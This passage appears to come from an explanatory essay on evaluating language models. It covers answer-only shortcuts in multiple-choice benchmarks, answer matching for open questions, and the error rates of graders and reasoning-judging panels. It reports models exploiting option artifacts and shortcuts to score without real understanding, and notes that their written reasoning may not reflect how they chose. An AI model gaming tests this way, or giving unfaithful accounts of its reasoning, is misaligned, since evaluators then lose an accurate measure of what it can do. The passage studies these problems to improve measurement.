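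The share of answers that were correct and free of shortcuts fell from 34.7% to 31.3%, so the models also abstained on some problems they could have solved properly. A score with penalties measures both what a model knows and how well it judges its chances of being right. For the score to be fair, the prompt has to state the penalty.

### Multiple choice without the question

Replacing yes/no questions with four-option questions halves the score from random guessing, but the wording of the options may provide clues about the question that "yes" and "no" don't.

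In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases. The largest gain was 33 points, by LLaMA-2 70B, which scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped the models pick the right answers.

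The researchers tested for memorised answers by removing anything that could distinguish the options, for example by making all four identical. A model could then know the right letter only by remembering it. Accuracy stayed close to the baseline, so memory of the letters can't explain the results. Judging each option alone didn't fully explain them either, which suggests that models sometimes compared the options, perhaps by noticing that three numbers were odd and one was even.

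Models could also sometimes guess a missing question. Given only the answer options from ARC, a school science benchmark, LLaMA-2 wrote a question to fit them and then answered it. In 43 cases, it chose the right answer and its question was answerable from the options. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original.

Researchers disagree about whether a model that answers correctly without seeing the question is cheating. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) treats such success as a fundamental flaw of multiple choice. On the other side, Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a contrast set of 820 questions, paired so that both questions in a pair have the same two options but different answers. A model that ignored the questions would score 50%. Twelve models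 kept almost the same ranking on this set as on the original questions, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. This is good evidence that shortcuts don't decide the ranking, but weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because the ranking would also stay the same if every model gained a similar number of points from the options.

In a follow-up, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) let 12 newer models reason before choosing an answer. When the questions were withheld, reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

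The written reasoning included crude shortcuts, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or inferred the question. On ARC, the inferred question matched the original's meaning 83% of the time when the model chose correctly and 9% of the time when it chose wrongly. Balepur and colleagues argue that such inference is a skill and not a defect. They are probably right about the models, but a benchmark that claims to test science should still report how models score when they see only the answer options, since inferring a question from four options is a different skill. The evidence comes from the models' own accounts of their reasoning, which may not reflect how they chose their answers.

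Benchmark writers can fix some items individually. One ARC question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

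### Grading open answers

Open questions have no options to exploit, but grading them requires deciding whether an answer such as "the Seahawks' stadium" matches the reference answer "CenturyLink Field". In answer matching, a language model compares the response with the reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that multiple-choice scores and language-model judges without a reference answer both agree poorly with human grading. Switching to answer matching significantly changed the rankings of several models.

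Grading errors can be compared directly with lucky guesses. If a model is truly right on a share *a* of questions, and the grader rejects a share *r* of right answers and accepts a share *f* of wrong ones, the measured score is

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

A yes/no test on which models flip coins when they don't know the answer acts like a grader that never rejects a right answer (*r* = 0) but accepts half of the wrong ones (*f* = ½). This halves the gap between two models' scores, while a grader that errs 5% of the time in each direction shrinks it by only a tenth. Even a somewhat careless grader can therefore distinguish models better than a yes/no format does. However, a grader's errors may favor particular models, such as those whose writing style resembles its own, whereas coin flips give the same expected benefit to models that know equally little.

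Judging the reasoning is much less reliable than matching answers. The panel in Ren and colleagues' study agreed with experts on 75.4% of solutions, missing 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagging 17% of the sound solutions. The researchers call their shortcut rates lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms, but which error is more frequent depends on how common shortcuts are. If only 10 of 100 solutions used a shortcut, the same error rates would give about four misses and 15 false alarms. False alarms alone could therefore account for the 14.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions that the panel flagged. They may be rarer in practice, since the experts' sample deliberately included many suspicious solutions and the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems.

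Making StrategyQA's questions open would also reveal some of the reasoning that a model is supposed to work out itself. For example, "How many years passed between Aristotle's death and the invention of the laptop?" is nearly impossible to guess, but it reveals which dates to compare.
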